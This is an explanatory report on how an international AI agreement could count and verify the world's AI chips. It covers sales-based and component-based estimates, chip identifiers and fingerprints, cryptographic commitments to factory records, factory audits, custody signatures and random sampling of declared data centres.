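Suppose Nvidia accounts for 13 million H100e (with an error of 17%), Google for 4 million (45%) and everyone else for 3 million (30%). If each error is the same in every quarter and independent of the other two, the total of 20 million H100e is uncertain by roughly 3 million, or 15%.

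This is three times the 5% error in the earlier example and fifteen times the 1% error. Three million H100e could perform about 3.8 × 10^28 FLOP in a year of 16-bit training, about 75 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

Nvidia's own statements narrow the range, but the figures may be rounded. If Huang rounded to the nearest million, his four million Hoppers could be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.5 million. His Blackwell figure was originally six million dies, with two dies in each chip, so rounding could put the count off by another 250,000 chips. A Blackwell counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, so the two errors together could reach 1.1 million H100e, or more than 5% of the world total.

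Epoch AI doesn't track some makers of AI chips, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Meta says it has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, mostly older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI thinks all the untracked chips together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, but 10% would be another 2 million H100e or so. Leaving out manufacturers can only make the total too low. A verifier who wanted a safe upper figure for production through 2025 would have to start from something like 25 million H100e.

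Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that have worn out, which is correct for a count of everything ever made.

### How fast the stock is growing

The best-known growth figure is 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a doubling every seven months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's work, gives a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI describes this as growth in total capacity, but a passage quoted by Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* shows that it fitted the trend to the computing power sold each quarter. Total capacity and sales grow at the same rate only if growth has been steady for a long time, and it hasn't been. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived, and Epoch AI estimates that they have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

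According to the newer figure in the previous section, the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 grew at that rate, the total passed 40 million by the end of September 2026. If instead sales, which were just over 10 million H100e in 2025, grew 2.5-fold a year, the total would be about 36 million. The older stock growth rate of 3.3-fold a year would give 49 million, so using an outdated growth rate for nine months adds more error than a verifier could accept from all sources combined.

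Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before. Those shipments equal a tenth of what all six designers had sold through 2025.

### Checking the total against components

Sales figures miss any chip that produced no revenue. Another way to estimate production is to track the scarce parts that AI chips require. Epoch AI does this with three parts for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

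The first is the logic wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across on which a factory prints dozens of processor dies. TSMC reports its revenue from each generation of manufacturing technology, and dividing that by an estimated price of about $17,500 to $20,000 per wafer gives the number of wafers. Almost all high-end AI chips then go through CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process for joining processor dies to memory. TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry reports of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. For HBM, it estimates the size of the whole market from the memory makers' revenue and estimates of their market shares, arriving at about $35 billion in 2025.

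The Nvidia H200 illustrates the conversion. It has one large logic die and six stacks of HBM, and about 60 of these dies fit on a wafer. The share of dies that work is called the yield. Packaging has a yield too, and a failed package usually wastes a good die and six good memory stacks. The table is based on invented component quantities and on the assumptions that 70% of dies work, 28 packages fit on a packaging wafer and 97% of packages succeed.

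| Available components | Calculation | Most H200s possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 logic wafers | 10,000 × 60 × 0.70 × 0.97 | 407,000 |
| 10,000 packaging wafers | 10,000 × 28 × 0.97 | 272,000 |
| 1.5 million HBM stacks | 1.5 million ÷ 6 × 0.97 | 242,000 |

The lowest figure is the limit, so with this much memory a factory could finish at most 242,000 chips, however many wafers it had left over.

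Epoch AI gives 50% to 85% as the typical range of yields for advanced logic dies. Across that range, the same 10,000 wafers would produce between 291,000 and 495,000 chips. If an inspector counted every wafer but didn't know the yield, their highest estimate of the output would still be 1.7 times their lowest. To get a true maximum, the inspector should assume the highest yield the factory could plausibly have achieved, because a factory could hide chips by reporting good dies as faulty.

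Wafers are the least useful of the three components for setting a limit. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' AI chips used only about 10% of leading-edge wafers in 2025, and much of the rest went into phones and other products. Apple alone probably used more wafers of TSMC's newest type than the four designers combined. If another 1% of leading-edge wafers secretly went into AI chips, the number of AI dies would rise by about a tenth.

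Packaging and memory set much tighter limits. The same four designers used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 90% of the world's HBM. The remaining memory was worth about $3.5 billion. At $15 per gigabyte, the 141 gigabytes in an H200 cost around $2,100, so the remaining memory was enough for about 1.6 million H200s after packaging losses. The spare packaging capacity was enough for 2.3 million. If the estimates of the four designers' known production are right, at most 1.6 million H100e could have been made beyond it in 2025. The true figure is surely lower, because Huawei, Meta and others also needed memory, and some of the apparent surplus is error.

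The leftover memory has already revealed stockpiling that sales figures could not, because stored memory produces no chip revenue but can be used in chips later. The share of HBM that Epoch AI couldn't attribute to the four designers rose to 36% in the last quarter of 2024, just before US restrictions on selling HBM to China took effect, and fell to 15% the following quarter. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung had exported about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024 alone.

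### Manufacturing lags and unsold chips

Components are made weeks before the finished chips are sold, so any comparison of the two has to allow for the lag. Epoch AI assumes that a factory finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging, which uses up the memory, begins about eight weeks before the sale. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they rise by about 19% in ten weeks. Anyone who compared this quarter's wafers with this quarter's chip sales would therefore find a surplus of wafers of about that size and might suspect secret production. The lag for logic is uncertain, at between 8 and 14 weeks, and sales growing at the same rate would rise by about 11% over that six-week range.

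Unsold chips cause a larger problem. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, made up of raw materials, unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished goods. Accountants value inventory at what it cost to make, which is about $3,480 for an H200. A billion dollars of H200s in inventory would be about 287,000 chips, while a billion dollars of H200 sales at $25,000 each would be 40,000.

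Reuters reported that about 700,000 of the chips in stock at the end of 2025 were H200s, which Nvidia probably intended for China once it had permission to export them. These account for $2.45 billion of the finished goods. If most of the rest was Blackwell chips, which cost $6,400 or somewhat more each to manufacture, Nvidia had at least another half a million of those. Together, the H200s and Blackwells would come to nearly 2 million H100e, about a tenth of the sales total, which doesn't include them.

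Export restrictions can leave chips in this position for a long time. When the US government blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing that by the manufacturing cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which agrees with separate reports of the number affected. The H20 is slow by the H100e measure, so these chips amounted to only about 100,000 H100e. Still, anyone making a global count would need to know what happened to each chip.

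### Errors that both methods share

Averaging two independent estimates reduces the expected error. If each has an error of 15%, their average has an error of about 10.6%. A large gap between them would also show that at least one was wrong. The component data can also rule out some errors. If the sales estimates implied more HBM than the world produced in 2025, they would have to be too high. Epoch AI puts the chance of that at about 5%.

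But these two estimates are not independent. Epoch AI calculates how many components the designers used by multiplying its own sales figures by the amount in each chip. If it has assumed too high a price for an Nvidia chip, it will have undercounted both the chips and the memory they used. The missing memory then appears in the leftover share, where it could equally be taken for stockpiles, memory in another company's chips or memory that was never made.

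Nvidia used about 69% of the world's HBM in 2025. If it made 15% more chips than Epoch AI estimated, it used another 10% of world supply, which would account for all the unattributed memory. The component check would therefore not catch an error as large as the one Epoch AI found in its Blackwell count.

Both datasets also draw on some of the same analysts, SemiAnalysis in particular. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to the bank JP Morgan's estimate of 192,000. Their estimates for Google are further apart, at 51,000 and 70,000 respectively. Banks don't publish their models, so it is hard to tell whether close estimates were made independently or based on the same report.

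Averaging two estimates that each have a 15% error reduces the error only to 13% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The component check would be properly independent only if someone counted finished packages and memory stacks directly, without starting from sales.

### Who holds the missing figures

The companies already know most of what outsiders are trying to estimate. Nvidia's record of how many chips of each model it has made, sold and kept in stock would narrow the range the most, because Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the total. Broadcom's record of shipments to each customer would help the second most, since Google has the largest share after Nvidia and one of the widest ranges. A one-sentence disclosure from Amazon replaced an estimate that was 1.1 million chips too high with a figure that Epoch AI considers accurate to about 10%.

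TSMC's records may be even more valuable. The company makes the dies for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon and packages most of their chips, so it could report how many working packages it produced for each customer. That count wouldn't depend on assumptions about prices, and an inspector who knew TSMC's actual yields could check it against the number of wafers used. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could provide a separate check by reporting how many HBM stacks they shipped and to whom. Neither set of records would determine Huawei's output, because SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer of advanced chips, has the yield data and Huawei knows how many TSMC-made dies it still has in storage.

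These companies keep such figures secret because competitors could use them to work out costs and customers could use them to bargain, but they could share the figures with an inspector in confidence. Totals from company records would probably reduce the error from about 15% to a few percent, and most of the remaining error would come from China and small manufacturers. A verifier would still be relying on the companies' own records, and could test them properly only by tracking individual chips.

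## Using factory records and chip identifiers to build an exact ledger

To track individual chips, a verifier needs a production ledger, a list with one entry for every AI chip made. Estimates based on revenue and prices give only a total, and if that total is 15% too low, the verifier can't tell from it which chips are missing. With a ledger, inspectors can tick off each chip they find. The remaining entries give the model, date of manufacture and first customer of each chip they haven't found.

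Nobody has published such a ledger for AI chips. Much of the information probably exists, though, because manufacturers want to trace each faulty chip back to the machine or batch that caused the fault.

### One chip from the wafer to its first buyer

The logic die of a chip like Nvidia's H200 begins as one small area of a silicon wafer. The factory engraves an ID on the wafer with a laser. This ID is typically 18 characters long, according to *Fingerprinting Chips for Traceability*, an article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. The factory can then log every machine the wafer passes through.

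Once the circuits are finished, a machine presses fine probes onto each die to test it, producing a map of which dies on the wafer work. During this stage, before the wafer is cut, the test equipment usually also writes an identifier into each die.

The dies then go to packaging. As Semiconductor Digest's *Die Traceability* explains, the machine that attaches the dies uses the wafer map to pick out the good ones, and the plant can record where each die went. The substrate, a small board underneath the dies, carries a square code of dots that cameras read at every step. At the end, the plant marks another code on the outside of the package and links it to the substrate's code. Slides by Lee (2026) for a chip-testing conference show that a chip made with TSMC's CoWoS process goes through three more rounds of tests during packaging. Each round adds results to the chip's file.

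The finished chip goes onto a circuit board, the board goes into a server, and somebody buys the server.

| Step | Identifier | What the record shows | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Engraved wafer ID | Batch and machines used | Chip factory |
| Die test | Electronic ID inside the die | Position on the wafer, test results | Factory or test company, and the chip's designer |
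| Packaging | Dot codes on substrate and package | Which dies are in which package | Packaging plant |
| Board | Board serial number | Which packages are on the board | Board manufacturer |
| Server | Server serial number | Which boards are in the server | Server assembler |
| First sale | Serial numbers on delivery papers | Buyer, date and address | Seller and buyer |

Tracing a chip is messier than the table suggests. The packaging plant may record which die is in a package, and the server assembler may record which server has that package, but an inspector can't trace the die to the server until someone joins the two records. Semiconductor Engineering's *Plugging Gaps in the IC Supply Chain* describes these joins as a common weak point and reports that manufacturers have mostly sorted dies by wafer, batch or test category. Huntley describes an industry task force that is working on standards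 for carrying one chip's identity through to the final system.

### The electronic chip ID

The identifier inside the die is an electronic chip ID, or ECID. It usually encodes the production batch, the wafer number and the die's column and row on the wafer. Only one die can come from a given position on a given wafer, so the combination is unique.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standardised the general ECID format in 2013, along with languages for programming and reading the ID, in standard 1149.1-2013 (Electronic Products & Technology, 2017). According to an article on the new standard in IEEE-USA InSight, the ID can also include the place of manufacture and the chip's speed and temperature grades. *Electronics Supply Chain Integrity Enabled by Blockchain*, a peer-reviewed paper by Xu, Rahman and colleagues (2019), lists much the same contents and describes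 ECIDs as well established, with iPhones as an example.

It is less certain that every AI chip has an internal ID in the standard format. SC Magazine's *Detecting and reducing counterfeit chips* calls the idea "far from universal", though it has caught on in complex devices such as processors. AI chips are very complex processors, so it would be surprising if they had no internal ID. But designers such as Nvidia or Google can use their own formats, and inspectors would then need them to explain how to read the IDs.

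To read an ECID, an inspector connects an adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board and sends the chip a command. The chip needs power, but nobody has to open its package. The chair of the IEEE working group told IEEE-USA InSight that suitable tools cost less than $250. For a chip in a working data centre, most of the cost would probably come from taking the server out of service and opening it.

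ECIDs are hard to alter because the chip stores them in tiny fuses. An intact fuse stands for 0 and a blown one for 1, and a blown fuse cannot be restored. Someone with the right access could turn some zeros into ones by blowing more fuses, but could not write an arbitrary ID. In the newsletter post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made*, Naci Cankaya points out that a full rewrite would mean stripping off the package with acid, editing the circuit with a focused ion beam and repackaging the chip. That seems impractical for thousands of chips costing $30,000 each. Cankaya also expects that a laboratory could find traces of the acid, but he found no published work demonstrating this.

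Someone could still alter an ID stored in one-way fuses by blowing more of them. For example, blowing one more fuse could change a die's column number from 4 (100 in binary) to 5 (101), so that it passes for its neighbour. Designers can prevent this by also storing, in fuses, a count of the ID's intact fuses. Blowing more fuses lowers the actual count but can only raise the stored count, so the two no longer match. Semiconductor Engineering warns more generally that attackers can compromise fuse-based storage, and that the memory used for ECIDs is becoming less reliable as circuits shrink.

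Copying IDs is a bigger problem for a count than altering them. A covert project can leave a hidden chip's ID unchanged if something at a declared site reports that ID to an inspector, just as a label with a copied serial number can stand in for a missing server. In *A Blockchain-Based Framework for Supply Chain Provenance*, also peer-reviewed, Cui, Dixon and colleagues consider ECIDs good for catching used chips sold as new but look to another technology, the physically unclonable function (PUF), for protection against clones.

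A PUF uses the small random differences between chips as a fingerprint. When ordinary on-chip memory powers up, each cell tends to settle on 0 or 1 depending on tiny variations in its transistors, and the resulting pattern differs from chip to chip. The factory can measure this pattern at the first die test and file it with the ECID. A decoy would then have to reproduce the pattern as well as the number. Heat, voltage and age can change the values some cells settle on, so the device reading the pattern has to correct for errors.

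### Publishing a fingerprint of TSMC's records

Cankaya proposes that TSMC protect its records now, before anyone has a strong reason to dispute them. He worries that an employee working for smugglers or a government could edit the database. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing manufacturing secrets. He argues that if staff can photograph confidential screens, some could perhaps delete chips from the database.

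TSMC would publish a cryptographic commitment, a short number that commits it to the contents of its records without revealing them. The number comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

Suppose TSMC has made four chips, A, B, C and D. It would build a structure called a Merkle tree:

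1. It hashes each chip's record separately, which gives four hashes.
2. It hashes A's and B's hashes together, which gives AB, and does the same with C's and D's to get CD.
3. It hashes AB and CD together. The result is the root, and TSMC publishes only this.

If inspectors later ask for the full list, TSMC hands over all four records and the inspectors repeat the calculation. If an employee has deleted B or changed a digit of D's ID, the result won't match the published root. TSMC can also prove that C was on the list without handing over the other records. It gives the inspectors C's record, D's hash and AB. They hash C's record, combine the result with D's hash to get CD, and combine that with AB to get the root. All they see of the other three chips is two meaningless-looking numbers. For a list of 20 million chips, the same proof needs only 25 such numbers.

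The root doesn't reveal how many chips are on the list either. That matters because a public database of IDs could reveal a manufacturer's yields, as Xu and colleagues note. But if TSMC shows somebody part of the tree, hashing alone isn't enough to hide an ECID. A batch of 25 wafers with 60 dies each has only 1,500 possible IDs, so anyone who knew the batch number could hash all of them and look for a match. To prevent this, TSMC would have to add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and keep that number secret.

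Web browsers already use Merkle trees to check public logs of website security certificates, and Cankaya cites more than 2.5 billion certificates logged since 2013. He is probably right that using Merkle trees for a chip ledger would cost almost nothing.

However, the published root proves only that the list hasn't changed. If TSMC made a fifth chip, E, and never entered it, the root would still be valid. Cankaya considers this threat "somewhat contrived" for past production, because somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. That argument is fair for chips made in 2022, but it gets weaker every year and wouldn't apply to chips made during treaty negotiations.

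The root also contains no information about where a chip went after it left the factory. If TSMC loses the underlying records, the root is useless, because nobody can reconstruct a list of chips from a hash.

TSMC may not have a complete record to commit to. Cankaya writes "most definitely" in his title but "in all likelihood" in his text, and he infers that the record exists from the usefulness of such records and the existence of the IEEE standard. TSMC's *Machine Learning for Quality Management* provides some support. It calls traceability by batch and wafer "now insufficient" and describes tracing materials and individual dies in the company's packaging plants. But TSMC may not have kept every record from the past several years, and it may not know which package each die ended up in when another firm did the packaging. Even a complete TSMC record would leave out chips made in other companies'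 factories, including China's.

### Auditing the factory

A commitment can't show that the list was complete to begin with, so inspectors have to check the list against the physical flow of materials. Guin, Huang and colleagues (2014) warn in their survey *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* that a dishonest factory can make extra chips "while pretending the yield is low". They were describing a factory that cheats the chip's designer, but it could cheat an inspector in the same way.

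An audit checks that everything that went into a production step either came out as good product or scrap, or is still there. The table shows a month's declared production of an H200-like chip. The numbers are invented, and the factory started the month with nothing in stock.

| Step | In | Failed or scrapped | Left in stock | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making wafers | 1,000 wafers | 10 wafers | 0 | 990 wafers |
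| Die test (60 dies per wafer) | 59,400 dies | 17,820 | 1,580 | 40,000 dies |
| Packaging | 40,000 dies | 1,200 | 800 | 38,000 chips |

Every row in the factory's own accounts adds up, so they give no cause for suspicion. The inspectors then check the suppliers' delivery records. At six stacks per chip, 40,000 packages should have used 240,000 stacks of HBM. The memory makers report delivering 252,000, and the inspectors find 6,000 in the storeroom, which leaves 246,000 that the plant must account for. That is 6,000 more than the recorded packages required, enough for another 1,000 chips. The plant has also used 1,465 packaging wafers. At 28 chips per wafer, it should have needed only 1,429, and the extra 36 are also enough for about 1,000 chips.

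There could be an innocent explanation, such as a trial run that ruined a lot of memory. To find out, the inspectors examine the scrap. After the good dies are picked off, the rejects normally stay in their original places on the sticky film that held the wafer. A gap where the wafer map shows a failed die means somebody took it. If 1,000 of the 17,820 "failed" dies are missing, checking 80 positions at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one gap.

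In this example the factory had packaged 1,000 working dies off the books. If 97% of the packages worked, it got 970 chips, which could do about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, a little over half the size of GPT-4's training run. To hide them, it only had to report that 30% of its dies had failed when the true figure was 28.3%. No outsider could have spotted that difference, because yields normally vary by much more. The audit worked because the memory makers' figures came from separate companies and the scrap was still there to inspect. If the factory had shredded its rejects without a witness, the inspectors could have suspected the diversion but not proved it.

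Estimating the number of chips from the number of HBM stacks also requires knowing the mix of products. Advanced packages now commonly have six to eight stacks, according to SemiWiki, so 240,000 stacks could supply 40,000 six-stack chips or 30,000 eight-stack ones. For a chip with two logic dies, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, the ledger has to link both dies' ECIDs to one package, or it will count each chip twice.

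Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors could monitor chip factories. To catch a factory that under-reports its output, he suggests putting instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supplies, checking what materials the factory buys, and permanently monitoring everything that leaves the site. To guard against undeclared machines, he would have inspectors check the building against its plans for secret rooms, and require owners to register the machines as well as the chips. Inspectors or cameras would also monitor the destruction of chips.

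Baker offers this to show that the methods exist, not to recommend a policy. He is tentatively optimistic because the strongest nuclear inspection systems have no known major failures, though some weaker ones missed secret facilities.

But guarding the exits is harder for chips than for missiles. An H200's logic die is about the size of a large postage stamp, and a thousand of them would weigh roughly a kilogram and a half, so somebody could carry them out in a bag. The dies are of little use until a plant joins them to HBM, so packaging plants and memory makers are probably better places to concentrate inspectors than the wafer factory's gates.

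Governments would also have to let the inspectors in. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes factory inspections among ten possible methods but classes them as dependent on the host country's permission. Inspecting the current supply chain would require permission from at least Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its advanced plants, and South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung are based.

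### Signed hand-offs between owners

A good audit establishes which chips left the factory. To track them after that, the verifier needs custody records, which digital signatures can make hard to forge. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a document with it, but anyone can check the signature. *End-to-End Traceability of ICs in Component Supply Chain for Fighting Against Recycling* (Zhang and Guin, 2020), cited by Cankaya, describes a scheme in which each company signs a chip's ECID as it passes the chip on.

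Cui and colleagues built a prototype ledger in which the seller signs to register a transfer, but ownership changes only when the buyer signs to confirm that the goods have arrived. Suppose a server assembler ships 125 eight-chip servers to a cloud company, which confirms 120. The other five stay in the assembler's name, so it has to explain what happened to 40 chips. If only the seller had to sign, the ledger would show all 1,000 chips at the cloud company even if thieves had stolen some on the way.

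Cui and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, would keep the records on a blockchain, a shared database in which no single member can secretly change an old entry. A count probably doesn't need one, because an inspectorate that kept the signed records and regularly published their Merkle root would get most of the same protection.

The more serious limitation is that the designers of these schemes wanted to protect buyers from counterfeits, so they could assume that the final buyer wanted an accurate record. Smugglers and front companies want a false record and will sign for deliveries that never took place. Their signatures still show who made the claim, so a government can question the last recorded holder of a missing chip. To confirm that a chip is at its recorded location, someone has to look, or the chip has to report where it is.

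The anti-counterfeiting schemes also don't reliably track a chip after its sale. In the scheme by Cui and colleagues, registration is optional for the final customer, and the system doesn't protect resales by customers who don't register. For a compute count, the period after the first sale matters most. The ledger would need a signed entry for every resale, repair, loan and destruction for as long as the chip could still work.

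### Chips already sold

For a chip made next month, the factory could record an ECID and a PUF fingerprint, inspectors could watch the packaging, and the first buyer could sign for delivery. Chips already in use have at best a factory record and then years of ordinary invoices from companies that didn't have to keep them in any particular form.

Some of the factory records may also be gone. Amkor, a large chip-packaging company, keeps individual chips' histories for at least 15 years for car makers but only five for commercial customers, according to its *Unit Level Traceability for Automotive Customers* (2019). TSMC may keep its records for longer, but under a five-year rule, the records of A100s packaged before October 2021 would already be gone.

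Scher and Thiergart allow for this by letting a count start with either monitoring at the factories or owners' declarations and physical inspections. For older chips, inspectors can combine the two by reading the ID of each chip they find and checking it off in whatever records TSMC and Nvidia still have. They can take a PUF fingerprint at the same time, since Intrinsic ID, which sells the technology, told Semiconductor Engineering that software can add it to existing chips with suitable memory. Later inspections can use the fingerprint to confirm that the owner hasn't swapped the chip for another, but it can't prove where the chip came from because there is no factory measurement to compare it with.

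Even an incomplete list of old chips would help inspectors search for the ones they can't find. Knowing that 5,000 missing chips came from consecutive batches that went to the same reseller would give them a far better lead than a gap of 5,000 in a world total. If one of those chips turned up years later in a customs seizure, its ECID would link it to the reseller.

At the current rate of growth, each month of delay adds roughly 3 million H100e to the chips inspectors would have to trace in this slower way.

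## Counting and checking the chips in declared data centres

A factory ledger shows which chips exist, but not where they are now. Owners would have to provide most of that information by declaring their chips and letting inspectors check. The amount of work depends largely on the number of owners.

### A few companies own most of the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. People in the industry call them hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, mostly in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

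The table applies Epoch AI's shares and company estimates to a world total of 20 million H100e. The last row is that total minus the other rows.

| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.2 million | 46% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies (official purchases) | 1.1 million | Just over 5% |
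| Everyone else | 3.3 million | About 17% |

CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Dozens of smaller neoclouds probably own most of the chips in the last row. The rest belong to companies such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025, and to research institutions such as the US national laboratories. Some chips in that row are probably in China, because smugglers seem to have obtained most of their chips through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies.

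Declarations from seven companies (the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI) would cover 78% of the world's AI computing power. Each further declaration would add much less. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds put together. If that is true of their computing power, those 15 would add at most 4 percentage points. Epoch AI doesn't divide the Chinese total among companies, but if a dozen firms held all of it, about three dozen declarations in all would cover up to 88%.

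The other 12%, the long tail, comes to 2.4 million H100e. If its owners have 1,000 H100e each on average, inspectors would need another 2,400 declarations. They couldn't ignore these owners, because together their chips could do 3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year of 16-bit training, about 60 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

These shares are still estimates. Epoch AI assigns about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted about 1 million H100e twice because it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. An inspectorate with a list of individual chips would catch such a mistake, because the same identifiers would appear under two owners.

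### Owners and users

The company that uses a chip is often not the one that owns it. Amazon has a campus in Indiana with about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e. Epoch AI presumes they are mainly or entirely for Anthropic. If both companies declared them, the count of located chips would be 470,000 H100e too high, which could hide a real shortfall of the same size. If neither declared them because each expected the other to, the chips would look missing.

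The usage figures in the next table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
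| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

Together these developers used about 6.1 million H100e, less than a third of the world total. A count based on users would also be less precise. The high estimate for Google DeepMind is 2.5 times the low one because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. An inspector in one of Google's data centres can count the chips without knowing how they are divided.

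Ownership is also complicated. Microsoft rents some chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its customers, and outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre. The simplest rule is probably for whoever operates a building to declare every chip in it once, naming the owner and any large tenants. Inspectors could then compare the declaration with the tenants' records. If a tenant was paying for 50,000 chips at a site whose operator had declared only 40,000, someone would have to explain the difference.

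### What owners would declare

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would require each government to submit a register of the AI chips in its country, leaving out the smallest clusters, within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. The register would state the chips' location, type and number, how they are linked, and their serial numbers or other identifiers where available. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, published the draft in November 2025.

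Governments would update the register at least every 90 days. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, about a fifth of all chips would be less than 90 days old at each update. The draft therefore also has inspectors follow each new chip from the factory until somebody installs it at a declared site. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and approval, except in an emergency. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so an owner couldn't remove it from the register by reporting it as scrap.

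Suppose a data centre declares 1,400 racks of 72 chips, or 100,800 chips in all. Inspectors would first compare the building with its floor plan to look for hidden rooms, as they would at a chip factory. Floor plans have a precedent in the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged site diagrams for their strategic weapons.

Inspectors could count the racks by walking through the building. But an empty rack can look much like a full one from outside, so they would also open some, count the chips inside and check a sample of the chips' electronic identifiers against the factory ledger.

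Power readings give a rough check on the number of chips in a whole building. CoreWeave's disclosures show that it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the server and network equipment. Epoch AI believes nearly all of those chips were H100s and H200s, and its separate calculation from server specifications gives 1,454 watts. A hall with 100,000 H100s should therefore draw up to about 147 megawatts for its computers. If the meter regularly showed 180 megawatts, the building could contain another 22,000 chips.

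The meter can't give an exact count, though. The two estimates of power per chip differ by a little over 1%, which in this hall is more than 1,000 chips. A low reading doesn't show that chips are absent, because they may be idle. The type of chip matters even more. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100 but needs only 1.4 times the electricity, so an owner who declared H100s and ran B200s could have nearly 1.8 times the declared computing power without drawing more electricity. Inspectors would have to look at the chips to detect the swap.

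After the first count, inspectors could put seals on the racks and cameras at the doors and loading bays. On later visits they could check the seals and recordings instead of counting everything again. The IAEA already does this at nuclear facilities, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Data centres would be harder to keep sealed, because technicians have to open racks for repairs. If 5% of chips needed repair each year, technicians would have to repair about 14 a day in a hall of 100,000. Each repair would need a log entry, camera footage and a new seal.

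### How many chips inspectors must check

Inspectors don't need to examine all 100,800 chips, let alone 20 million. They can pick entries from the register at random and check that each chip is present and is the model declared. If a share *p* of the entries is false, the chance that every one of *n* random checks finds nothing wrong is:

(1 − p)^n

If 1% of entries are false, each check has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance of finding nothing in 299 checks is 0.99^299, or just under 5%, so inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If 0.1% are false, they need 2,995 checks for the same chance, about ten times as many. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the share of false entries.

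The table assumes a register of 20 million H100s. The last column shows how much computation a covert project could do in a year of 16-bit training if it had all the chips behind the false entries.

| False entries | Number of chips | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance | Possible hidden run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 299 | 459 | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
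| 0.04% | 8,000 | 7,488 | 11,511 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the register. Detecting that 1% of entries are false takes about 299 checks whether the register lists 200,000 chips or 20 million, just as an opinion poll needs no more people in a large country than in a small one. Fewer than 7,500 checks worldwide could probably reveal that 8,000 listed chips were missing, which is a modest amount of work for an inspectorate.

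However, these checks can't reveal undeclared chips. And 299 clean checks don't prove that every entry is true, because a register with 0.2% of its entries false would pass more than half the time.

A false entry may also be an honest mistake. If 0.5% of entries are wrong because a technician moved a server and forgot to record it, inspectors making 299 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one. They would then have to find out where the chip went.

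The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false entry. If a decoy passes one time in five, inspectors need 373 checks instead of 299. No number of checks will help if every decoy passes, so inspectors need identifiers that are hard to copy.

### Clustered entries and moving chips

Inspectors would have to travel all over the world to check 299 chips drawn at random from a global register. It would be much cheaper to pick a few data centres and check many chips at each, but false entries may not be spread evenly, so this could miss any concentrated in the other data centres.

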